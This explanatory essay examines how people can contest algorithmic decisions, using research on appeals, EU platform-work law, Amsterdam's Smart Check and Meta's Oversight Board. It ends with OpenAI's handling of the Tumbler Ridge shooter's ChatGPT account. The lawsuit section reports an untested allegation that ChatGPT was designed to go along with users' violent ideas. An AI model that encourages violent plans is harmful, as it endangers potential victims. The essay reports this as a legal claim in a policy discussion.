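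In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues found that appeals did help. Their 267 participants read about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had refused a loan. Versions of the story differed in whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained its decision, and whether software decided alone or an employee checked the cases in which the software's confidence was low. In some versions Kim had no appeal, in others Kim could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, and in the rest Kim could ask a different person to decide again from the original information.

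Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, with no significant difference between them. Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly. Whether Kim wanted a house or a holiday made no measurable difference to the ratings of the procedure.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Yurrita and colleagues measured the fairness of the procedure by averaging answers to seven questions, one of which asked whether the decision could be corrected. Appeals had by far their largest effect on that question, as one would expect, because an appeal is a way to correct a decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of whether Kim could express views rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one. The average rating of whether Kim could influence the outcome rose from −1.69 to no more than −1.21. Even with an appeal, the typical participant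 thought that Kim had little voice or influence.

Experience may explain some of the remaining difference. People have used Facebook for years and may doubt that it reads appeals, whereas the bank in Kim's study was invented, so participants had no reason to distrust its promise. Ride-hailing drivers who have heard other drivers' stories are probably more like the Facebook users.

People who rated the fairness of an appeal on a screen gave the two kinds about the same score. They did not seem to mind much whether the driver could send new evidence or only have someone new read the same file. This is awkward for the company, because the difference should matter to anyone who wants more accurate decisions.

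### Does it matter that a person decides?

In the loan experiment, having an employee check the doubtful cases did not change how fair participants thought the procedure was. The results were about seven times more likely if the check had no effect than if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, the check made the bank seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

Two years later, much of the same team got a more favourable result in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025). They interviewed 21 holiday-rental landlords, then showed 223 others a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person working with software was more able and better-intentioned than software alone. Those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also tended to call the process fair. Whether the software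 followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities had no clear effect.

Wang and colleagues found an even larger effect. They asked each of 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems eight times. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a person, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent audit for bias.

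| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that applicants chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal to a person | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
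| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The studies' results probably differ partly because the person's role differed. The bank employee only checked cases that were difficult for the software, so Kim's application might never have reached the employee. In the hiring study, by contrast, the person made the final choice. Baum and Laux call the person who decides on an application a "gate".

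The 28.7 points may overstate how much a human decision-maker would soothe a suspended driver. Job seekers saw two systems side by side, which draws attention to the differences, but a suspended driver sees only one procedure. Yurrita and colleagues describe earlier work by Nagtegaal in which people preferred a mixed human and software decision for complex tasks only when they could compare the options directly.

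People also care about speed. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. In the loan experiment, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, but 47 saw an advantage in a fast process without people, because Kim could then look for a loan elsewhere. A driver losing fares every day might well prefer a quick answer from software to a considered one from a person in two weeks, especially if the driver could still appeal the software's answer to a person.

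### Do people want an appeal only to correct mistakes?

Because Wang and colleagues varied the error rate, they could also test why people value an appeal. If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more mistakes. An appeal that corrects half of all wrongful rejections lowers a qualified applicant's risk of ending up rejected by 5 percentage points when the error rate is 10%, and by 15 points when it is 30%.

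The choices did not follow this pattern. If the value of an appeal had been proportional to the error rate, it would have risen from about 8 percentage points to about 23, but the team could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. The value of a human evaluation from the start was just as steady. The value of having a person decide did not rise either, and may have fallen slightly at the highest error rate.

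This fits the idea that people value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, but there are other explanations. Applicants read only that an appeal was available, not how often appeals succeeded. They may have assumed that a company with a bad system would also run bad appeals, which would cancel out the greater need for them. Some may not have worked out that an appeal is more useful when the system makes more errors. Applicants also preferred a person who sees every application to one who sees only those the software has passed. That preference did not grow with the error rate, even though a person who sees only the passed applications cannot correct a wrongful rejection.

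### What people say they need in order to contest

Before the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest after a refusal. Of these, 28 would challenge the factors behind the decision or the weight of each, and ten would challenge the use of AI. They most often preferred an explanation that showed both how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. In the main experiment, 51 of the 134 participants who saw such an explanation still wanted to know more about the process or the software.

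Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argues that people therefore also need to know why an organisation built the system and put it to use. Our driver can start arguing about the beer after learning that "the word alcohol led to the suspension". But the driver needs to know why the company chose that rule to argue that a smell should never close an account by itself. The people who wrote appeals for Vaccaro and colleagues often wanted to make this second kind of argument. They criticised the decision, the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal form with only one box, for "why your case is an exception", gives people nowhere to make these broader criticisms.

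Users also have more basic needs, such as being told how to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of social media users who had lost content. The 230 who appealed had trouble with the process, and some said the platform had told them that they could appeal but not how. Another 245 did not appeal, some because they expected no reply. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, Suzor, Myers West and colleagues used 380 survey responses from moderated users to identify what platforms fail to tell them. They concluded that platforms should answer to independent outsiders as well as publish information. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* studied people who had lost posts or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, and found serious gaps in the platforms' automated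 appeals. Many people who have been through moderation probably have a grievance, so these accounts are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that users who designed their own ways of contesting moderation in workshops also asked for compassion. Similarly, 47 participants in the loan study wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person.

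*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined public submissions on AI policy in Australia and found that many asked for human review, but few considered whether existing forms of review suit decisions by software. In those reviews, people look for human errors and biases, so they may miss the mistakes software makes. For example, a manager who is used to asking whether a colleague disliked the driver may not think to check whether the software treats every spilled drink as drunk driving.

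### Perceived fairness, compliance and actual fairness

Nearly all these experiments measured perceived fairness or people's preferences. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) say in *An integrative framework*, a review of research on justice at work and elsewhere, that they are concerned with perceptions and not with any objective definition of justice. They also report that a fair procedure mainly improves people's opinion of the institution, while satisfaction with the result depends more on whether the result itself seems fair. After a good hearing, the driver might therefore think better of the company but still be just as angry about losing the account.

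Compliance is behaviour. A suspended driver might comply by staying off the app instead of working under a cousin's name, or by airing out the car after bar trips once the account is back. People comply for many reasons, including need. In the hiring study, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 150 of them, or 7.8%, doubted that it was legitimate and intended to apply anyway. A ride-hailing company therefore cannot assume that drivers who keep working consider its suspensions fair.

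Even that figure measures only intentions. The job seekers were not applying for a real job, could not reject both systems, and did not have to wait or fill in forms for the appeals they chose. Kim's 267 judges had no loan at stake and typically finished in under eight minutes. These studies can show which features people like when they read about them. To learn whether hearings reduce evasion or lawsuits, a company would have to track what drivers do after real suspensions.

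To find out whether decisions are actually fair, someone has to check whether the company treats similar drivers alike, relies on accurate information and reaches the right result. Drivers' opinions can't establish this, because a driver who was drunk may be outraged by a careful suspension, and an innocent driver may accept a careless one because the agent was kind.

### Hearings that cannot change the outcome

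A kind agent who cannot reopen accounts is a problem for anyone who defends hearings because they increase acceptance. Suppose the company gives every suspended driver a ten-minute call with such an agent. If the 1990 result carries over, drivers will think the process fairer, and the company will gain their goodwill without correcting any mistakes.

The harm would fall on innocent drivers. Suppose 100 wrongly suspended drivers would normally take their cases to an outside panel that reverses three in four of these suspensions. If the call persuades 20 of them to drop the matter, 15 accounts that the panel would have restored stay closed. Green's warning that weak human oversight can make faulty software look acceptable also applies here, but the people reassured are the drivers with the most reason to complain.

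Some evidence suggests that people are not easily reassured. None of the appeals that Vaccaro and colleagues tested raised ratings, and participants in the loan study still thought that Kim had little voice. But those appeals were online. A friendly conversation might reassure people more, and it is risky for that reason.

One reply is that the person who hears the driver must be able to change the outcome, as Yurrita and colleagues require in their 2025 definition of human intervention. In practice, the analyst should hear from the driver before deciding the case and answer the driver's main point in the written decision.

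This need not make people less willing to accept the company's decisions. In the 1990 experiment, students who spoke while the goal was still open rated the procedure higher than those who spoke after it was set. The company loses only the goodwill it could have won from hearings it had already decided to ignore.

A conversation can still be useful when it can't change the result. If the city has withdrawn a driver's licence, the company may have to keep the account closed, but an employee can explain what happened and note a complaint about the rule. The employee should say at the start that the account will stay closed, so the driver can decide whether to spend the ten minutes on the call or on an appeal to the city.

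## Can unions, advocates or citizen panels speak for the people affected?

Many suspended drivers never use their right to appeal, and those who do can argue only about their own case. A union, an advice centre or a panel of users could take over some of the work of challenging decisions, but then someone other than the driver chooses which cases and arguments to put forward.

### Why many people do not contest alone

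Contesting a suspension takes time and money, and a suspended driver has just lost income. Suppose two weeks of missed fares come to €1,200 and a lawyer charges €2,000. Even a driver who is certain to win back the fares would end up €800 poorer unless the company has to pay the lawyer. Other drivers do not know that they can ask for a human review, or cannot write a persuasive appeal in the company's language. Some are afraid to complain. A driver with a three-day block may worry that a complaint will make it permanent, or that the app will offer fewer trips afterwards.

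A driver also cannot see a pattern from one case. Suppose one in ten of the company's drivers works mainly near bars at night, and the software suspends drivers regardless of where they work. A union with 40 suspended members would expect about four of them to be night drivers. If it finds 16, the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in a million. The union then has a good reason to ask the company for its figures, although this does not prove that the rule is faulty, because night drivers may be more likely to join the union or more likely to drink.

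Some of the 65 Australian submissions analysed in *Conceptualising Contestability* proposed allowing class actions, partly because these cost each person less and partly because software tends to harm people as members of a group. Others proposed letting government bodies, lawyers and other organisations contest a decision on someone's behalf. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria suggested extending the right to contest to people whom an algorithm might affect in future, which would let drivers challenge the alcohol rule before it affected them.

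Australia's appeals tribunal overturned individual Robodebt debts because of faults in the whole scheme, but the government kept sending notices. Only after a class action did it concede that the scheme was unlawful and agree to refund people. A French human rights group's complaint for more than 170 Uber drivers also probably achieved more than separate appeals would have.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

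The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) gives representatives a formal role in both individual cases and oversight of the automated system. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Most of its rules on software protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

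Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It also has no exception for emergencies, so a company that wants to suspend a driver who may be drunk at midnight needs someone on duty. The article does not define what counts as taking a decision, which leaves room for the familiar argument over whether analysts who approve everything are really deciding.

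Article 11, which covers reasons and review, requires the company to give the driver written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The company cannot avoid this duty by adding a reviewer, because it applies even if the software only supported the decision. The company must also name a contact person who can discuss the facts with the driver and has the competence, training and authority for the job. But it does not have to hear from the driver before it decides.

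The driver can then ask for a review, or a representative can ask on the driver's behalf where national law or practice allows it. The company has two weeks to send the driver a precise, reasoned answer in writing. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. The deadline for corrections is two weeks from "the adoption of the decision", which could mean the original suspension. In that case, the deadline might expire before the driver has an answer.

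Article 11 excludes "business users", who have separate rights under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. Ride-hailing drivers are probably not business users, for the same reason that they probably cannot use the Digital Services Act.

The directive also requires oversight of the whole system. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how decisions made or supported by its software affect workers, and it must involve workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must take steps such as changing the system or no longer using it. The staff who oversee and evaluate the system must be able to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

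Other articles address the obstacles that keep individuals from contesting decisions. Companies may not retaliate against drivers who complain. They must provide a private channel through which drivers can contact one another and their representatives, and may not monitor it. A group of 40 suspended drivers could use this channel to find out that 16 of them work near bars. Representatives can also bring or join court cases, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence.

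A representative's rights depend on whether the drivers are employees. The directive requires national governments to presume that drivers are employees if the company directs and controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Representatives of genuinely self-employed drivers have fewer rights, and only if national law recognises such representatives.

| What representatives can do | For employed drivers | For self-employed drivers |
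|---|---|---|
| Receive detailed information about the software | Yes | Only to protect personal data |
| Request a review for a driver | Where national law allows | Where national law allows, and only to protect personal data |
| Receive the results of the two-yearly evaluation | Yes | Only to protect personal data |
| Take part in that evaluation | Yes | No right |
| Be consulted before major changes to the software | Yes | No right |
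| Bring in an expert, at the company's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country | Yes | No right |
| Go to court or to an authority | Yes | Yes |

The restriction to personal data may matter less in a single case, since a suspension based on a complaint and sensor data clearly uses personal data. It matters more for the evaluation, because a union of self-employed drivers can receive the results but has no right to help choose the questions, such as whether the software suspends night drivers too often.

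### National law after the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written it into law and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Two days after the deadline, 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) added Lithuania, citing EUobserver. It also reported that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive and that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans.

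Until a country writes the directive into national law, a driver there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, because EU directives are addressed to governments. The driver can still rely on the GDPR, but a representative has no new right to request a review or join an evaluation.

The delays have different causes. Poland published its bill only in August 2026 and received more than 700 comments, according to an opinion piece in Interia, *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*. The German government was still drafting its own in May. The Federal Council, which represents the German states, has since passed a non-binding resolution calling for food delivery companies to employ their couriers directly (Angene 2026, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*). Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to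 weaken the directive, as employers' groups have asked it to. The European Commission can take late countries to court, where they risk fines.

Estonia met the deadline with a minimal law. A ministry adviser told dv.ee (*Платформы довольны*, 2026) that under the draft, a person has to take part when a platform dismisses someone, blocks their account or limits their pay, and a worker can demand a review if nobody did. "Take part" sounds weaker than the directive's wording, although that may only reflect the adviser's summary. The ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt both welcomed the minimal approach. ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026) reports that Kaire Holts, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, observed strong lobbying by one platform while workers' representatives were apparently absent.

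### A joint committee on algorithms in Spain

Unions do not have to wait for a directive if they can negotiate with the company. Just Eat, a food delivery company that employs couriers in Spain, signed a collective agreement with the country's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT, in December 2021. A Spanish law of the same year already required companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to a job. The agreement created a permanent joint committee of company and union representatives, known as the "algorithm committee", where the company shares this information.

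Just Eat agreed to tell the committee what information its software uses to organise work, such as contract types, hours and couriers' preferences. It also promised that people would supervise the software and that it would not use data that could lead to discrimination, such as sex or nationality. A committee like this can meet before anyone loses a shift or an account. At the ride-hailing company, a similar committee could ask how the software treats the word "alcohol" and propose that an analyst call the driver first.

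Very little is known about what the committee has achieved. There seems to be no public count of the rules it has changed or the couriers it has helped, and no study comparing couriers' treatment before and after. The agreement shows that a company can share such information with unions and stay in business, which answers one common objection. It is unclear whether the unions can make much use of the information, since the parameters of scheduling software are hard to judge without technical help. This is presumably why the directive lets employees' representatives bring in an expert.

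The directive allows governments to leave more specific rules on information, oversight and review to collective agreements. A union could therefore negotiate a hearing before a suspension, which Article 11 does not require. Self-employed drivers used to face an extra obstacle, because competition law can treat an agreement among independent businesses as a cartel. In 2022 the Commission said EU competition law does not prevent collective agreements for people who work alone through platforms.

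### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted representatives before it used an algorithm to choose people for investigation. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker checks for irregularities and can refer a suspicious application to the city's investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

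The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, intending it to eventually replace the caseworker who makes the first selection. The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It labelled applications as worth investigating or not, and an enforcement employee then checked the label, according to the official register at algoritmes.overheid.nl. Smart Check was a trigger in the sense used here and did not itself refuse anyone welfare, but even an escalation that ended well meant intrusion and delay for the applicant.

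In autumn 2021 the developers presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings the council asked the city to stop. In its March 2022 letter it argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate. It also considered the use of age discriminatory. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control as well.

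The city removed age and some other variables but continued. In a May 2022 test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The council could not have seen this bias in a presentation. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The developers then retrained the model with more weight on some past cases than others, and the difference between Dutch and other applicants disappeared in tests.

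A pilot with real applications began in April 2023 to test whether the model found more unlawful applications, flagged fewer people wrongly, reduced bias and made the selection easier to explain. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis could not establish whether it discriminated. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the journalists' investigation goes further, reporting that some biases remained, including one against women.

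Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, recommended ending the project. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped it because he could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Certainty is a demanding standard that the caseworkers would not have met either. If the city's figures on false positives are right, stopping the model may mean that more people face a pointless investigation. But applicants can challenge a caseworker's suspicion more easily than a score, and a faulty model would repeat its mistake across the whole city.

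openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role. That is fair as far as the variables are concerned. The council's main request was to stop, however, and the city did so only twenty months later, after a pilot and an expert's advice pointed in the same direction. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the project. If so, the city was asking for advice it could not follow without giving up, which it might have discussed with the council at the start.

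### Panels of citizens that decide cases

The council could advise on the system but had no part in individual cases. A citizen panel, also called a digital jury, votes on the outcome of individual cases instead. The company picks the panel from its users, often by lot, and shows them the file before they vote.

Some companies have let panels of users judge disputed cases. From 2011 until 2014, Riot Games, which publishes the game *League of Legends*, ran a "Tribunal" in which experienced players read the chat logs of reported players and voted to punish or pardon them. The Chinese shopping site Taobao has used panels of volunteer buyers and sellers to settle disputes. A ride-hailing company could ask three drivers, three passengers and a neutral chair whether the complaint about the smell justified closing the account.

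Juries could be independent of the company and judge cases more as the community would. In *Digital Juries* (2020), Fan and Zhang built two versions for decisions about online posts, one in which jurors voted without talking and one in which they discussed the case first. The jurors considered these juries more procedurally just than platforms' usual moderation, but disagreed on whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform.

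People who only read about a jury are less impressed. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, each randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, though the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best. The ratings depended more on whether participants agreed with a decision than on who had made it.

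The two results are compatible, because only the jurors see how carefully the others work. Someone who just reads the word "jury" may think of the comments under a news article. Neither study asked people who had lost an account or an income. A driver might prefer a jury that includes other drivers to a panel of experts chosen by the company, or might strongly object to strangers reading the complaint.

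A legitimate panel can also reach the wrong decision. Jurors who see only the file lack any information missing from it, just as extra analysts would. But drivers on the panel may know things a fraud analyst might not, such as how long the smell of beer stays in a car.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board resembles the expert panel that participants in the 2022 study preferred. It has reviewed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since late 2020. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and are not elected by users. Meta pays for the board through a trust meant to keep it independent of the company.

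A person whose post Meta has removed can appeal to the Oversight Board after using the company's own appeals, and so can a person who reported a post that stayed up. Meta can also refer cases. A panel of Board members reads written statements from Meta and the person who appealed, and the Board normally invites one from whoever wrote the post, if that is someone else. It also asks outside experts for advice and invites public comments, so an organisation that represents a minority can explain what a slur means in a particular country. The Board therefore hears from an unusually wide group of people, though only in writing.

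Meta must carry out the Board's decision on the post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's recommendations about Meta's general rules are not binding, but Meta must reply to them publicly.

Few people benefit directly. According to the Board's annual report for 2022, users submitted nearly 1.3 million appeals that year, and the Board published 12 full decisions, about one for every 100,000 appeals. It chooses cases that raise wider questions. This is sensible for a body of its size, because one good recommendation can help many users who never appealed. But a suspended driver with an ordinary complaint about beer would have almost no chance of being heard by a board like this. The Board first took up permanent account bans in January 2026.

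### Consultation without influence

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn that companies can use participation for show, which they call "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who identify traffic lights in pictures to prove that they are human are probably doing the first kind, because their answers can help train software. Consultation means asking people for their opinion, usually once and briefly. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power.

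Appeals can also become unpaid work if the ride-hailing company uses drivers' explanations to correct its data and improve its software but seldom restores their accounts. Drivers may still benefit as a group if the software gets better at distinguishing a spilled drink from a drunk driver.

Delgado and colleagues sort participation by how much the participants can change. An organisation may consult people, include them in parts of the design, collaborate with them or let them own the result. The researchers' 2023 survey found that participants in most projects had little power to decide. Amsterdam consulted its council. Just Eat's committee goes somewhat further because it is permanent and the unions have a contract to enforce. In the directive, "consultation" means an exchange of views, and the representatives who take part in the evaluation every two years have no vote on its findings.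 Drivers in New York own the Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing company they launched in 2021.

Under German labour law, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, which represents employees, and must do more than consult it before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A works council at a ride-hailing company could insist that the company call drivers before suspending them. German law does not give this right to self-employed drivers. Requiring agreement causes delay, and a council that distrusts all software might block a system that treats employees better than their managers do.

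The findings in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) seem more encouraging, but the study includes only projects whose public documents showed a way for people to influence decisions. It excluded projects that merely asked for opinions, so it cannot show how common those are. Among the 131 participatory AI projects it maps, community leadership, joint design and governance dominate. People took part mostly when organisations defined the problem, evaluated the system or oversaw it, and less often when engineers built and trained the model. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German and found that many projects lack confirmation from independent sources.

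How much power people gain from being consulted therefore depends on what the organisation must do when it disagrees with them. Meta must restore a post if the Board says so, whereas Amsterdam was free to reject its council's advice. Non-binding consultation can still be worthwhile, since the objection to age changed the Smart Check model. A lack of expertise does not justify limiting people to comments. Donors and volunteers set priorities for a food charity, and *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 lay participants who wrote their own fairness criteria for credit scoring.

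### Whom a representative may leave out

Drivers do not all want the same thing. Holts found that about 70% of Estonia's platform workers also have a salaried job. Full-time drivers are more likely to have time for union meetings, and they might accept a rule that protects drivers with thousands of completed trips but leaves decisions about newcomers to the software. A union also has to choose which cases to take. It may prefer a driver with a clear video to one with a confused account involving beer, and some members may not want it to defend anyone accused of drunk driving.

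In Amsterdam, one council had to speak for people whose interests conflicted. Before the city adjusted the model, it wrongly flagged more men and foreign nationals, while caseworkers wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals. Whatever the council advised about the algorithm, one group would bear more of the remaining mistakes, and the people in that group were unlikely to know they were in it.

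The make-up of the body matters too. The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before the final vote on Smart Check, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A newer council advises on welfare. It has up to twelve seats, and at least six must go to clients or representatives of clients' organisations, under the *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). That is a stronger guarantee than a general promise of diversity, but representatives of organisations could fill all six seats, so the rule does not ensure that any member lives on welfare.

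Choosing people by lot avoids the problem of activists and insiders, but a random panel can leave out the people affected. If one driver in ten works near bars at night, a randomly chosen panel of seven drivers will include no night driver 48% of the time (0.9⁷). With twelve members the figure is 28%, and with 25 it is still 7%. A company can reserve a seat for night drivers, but only if it already knows that they have the problem.

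Funding from a company can make a representative cautious about criticising it. Uber's funding may help New York's Independent Drivers Guild get drivers' accounts restored, but it may also make it harder for the Guild to challenge the rules used to close them. A union funded by members' fees is freer to criticise the company but has less reason to help drivers who have not joined.

For these reasons, representation should add to the driver's own rights, not replace them. The directive does this reasonably well, since the driver can request a review without a union and receives the answer even if the union made the request. The driver should also be able to see and correct what the union submits, because the union did not witness what happened.

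The passenger has no comparable representative. Drivers' unions have no duty to passengers, works councils represent staff, and the company's concern for passengers' safety competes with its interest in avoiding claims. A mixed jury would include people who use the service, but they would know no more than the other jurors about what this passenger saw that evening.

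## Should families, police or people at risk be told?

The passenger in the driver's case knows that there was a complaint, but in other cases the people with the most at stake do not know about the review. Suppose the driver, furious about the suspension, tells a chatbot that the passenger "should pay for this". Software at the chatbot company flags the message as a possible threat and escalates it to a reviewer. The driver may want to sue for the lost fares or may plan to go to the address where the trip ended. The reviewer could tell the police, the driver's family or the passenger, but cannot ask any of them for information without revealing that there is a case.

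### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human review. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

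About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. A later Journal report, relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, describes a meeting that summer at which staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. Investigators wanted to report far more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, and the company pointed to the distress that a young person and their family suffer when police turn up unannounced.

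People at the same meeting discussed two American teenagers. OpenAI had reported a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It decided not to report a Texan who role-played a school shooting for hours and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as OpenAI's employees know, he has not hurt anyone. Whether an attack follows doesn't by itself show if a decision was right, because the reviewers had only the conversations to go on. These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and outsiders cannot check them against the conversations.

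On 10 February 2026, the British Columbia user, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school in Tumbler Ridge, where she killed an educational assistant and five pupils before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. After her name became public, it found that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning offenders had missed.

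In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the same account under its current criteria. Reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. She writes that work on the new criteria began "several months ago". If they were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have used them to re-examine accounts it had already banned but not reported, but she mentions no such check.

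Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

### What British Columbia alleges

On 21 September 2026, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. They allege that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders refused. They also allege that OpenAI let a user come back after removing them for violent misuse, and that it designed ChatGPT to go along with violent ideas instead of refusing. They want OpenAI to pay for public costs such as policing, health care and a new school. Tech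 Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that they also want a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

No court has tested any of this. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 37 earlier suits over the shooting in the same court and finds that the province's eight claims repeat, word for word, the headings of a claim by the educational assistant's family. The repetition shows that the lawyers agree on a legal theory, but not how strong the evidence is. The province expects to amend its complaint once it obtains the chat logs, which its attorney general says OpenAI has refused to show it.

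The families' lawyers also allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits and argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. The attorney general responds that the decision not to report was made in California. Damages would probably be much lower in Canada, so both sides have a financial reason to care where the cases are heard.

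The complaint also asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. This may be hard to prove. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the law professor Robert Diab notes that police and mental health professionals already knew a good deal about the shooter, including concerns about firearms, while OpenAI had only her conversations. He concludes that the deeper failure may lie in mental health and crisis care. But what the police already knew is also a reason to report, because they, unlike OpenAI, could have combined the conversations with what they knew about the firearms.

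### How many cases reach the police now

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. At that pace it would make about 800 a year, at least 26 times the 15 to 30 that the Journal reported for the earlier period. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but the increase is probably real.

The number of referrals is little help in judging whether they were right. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to an arrest, or how many users or conversations they came from. OpenAI says the referrals disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support.

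One of those reports concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had raised an idea himself or was responding to a suggestion from ChatGPT. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but that is not yet known.

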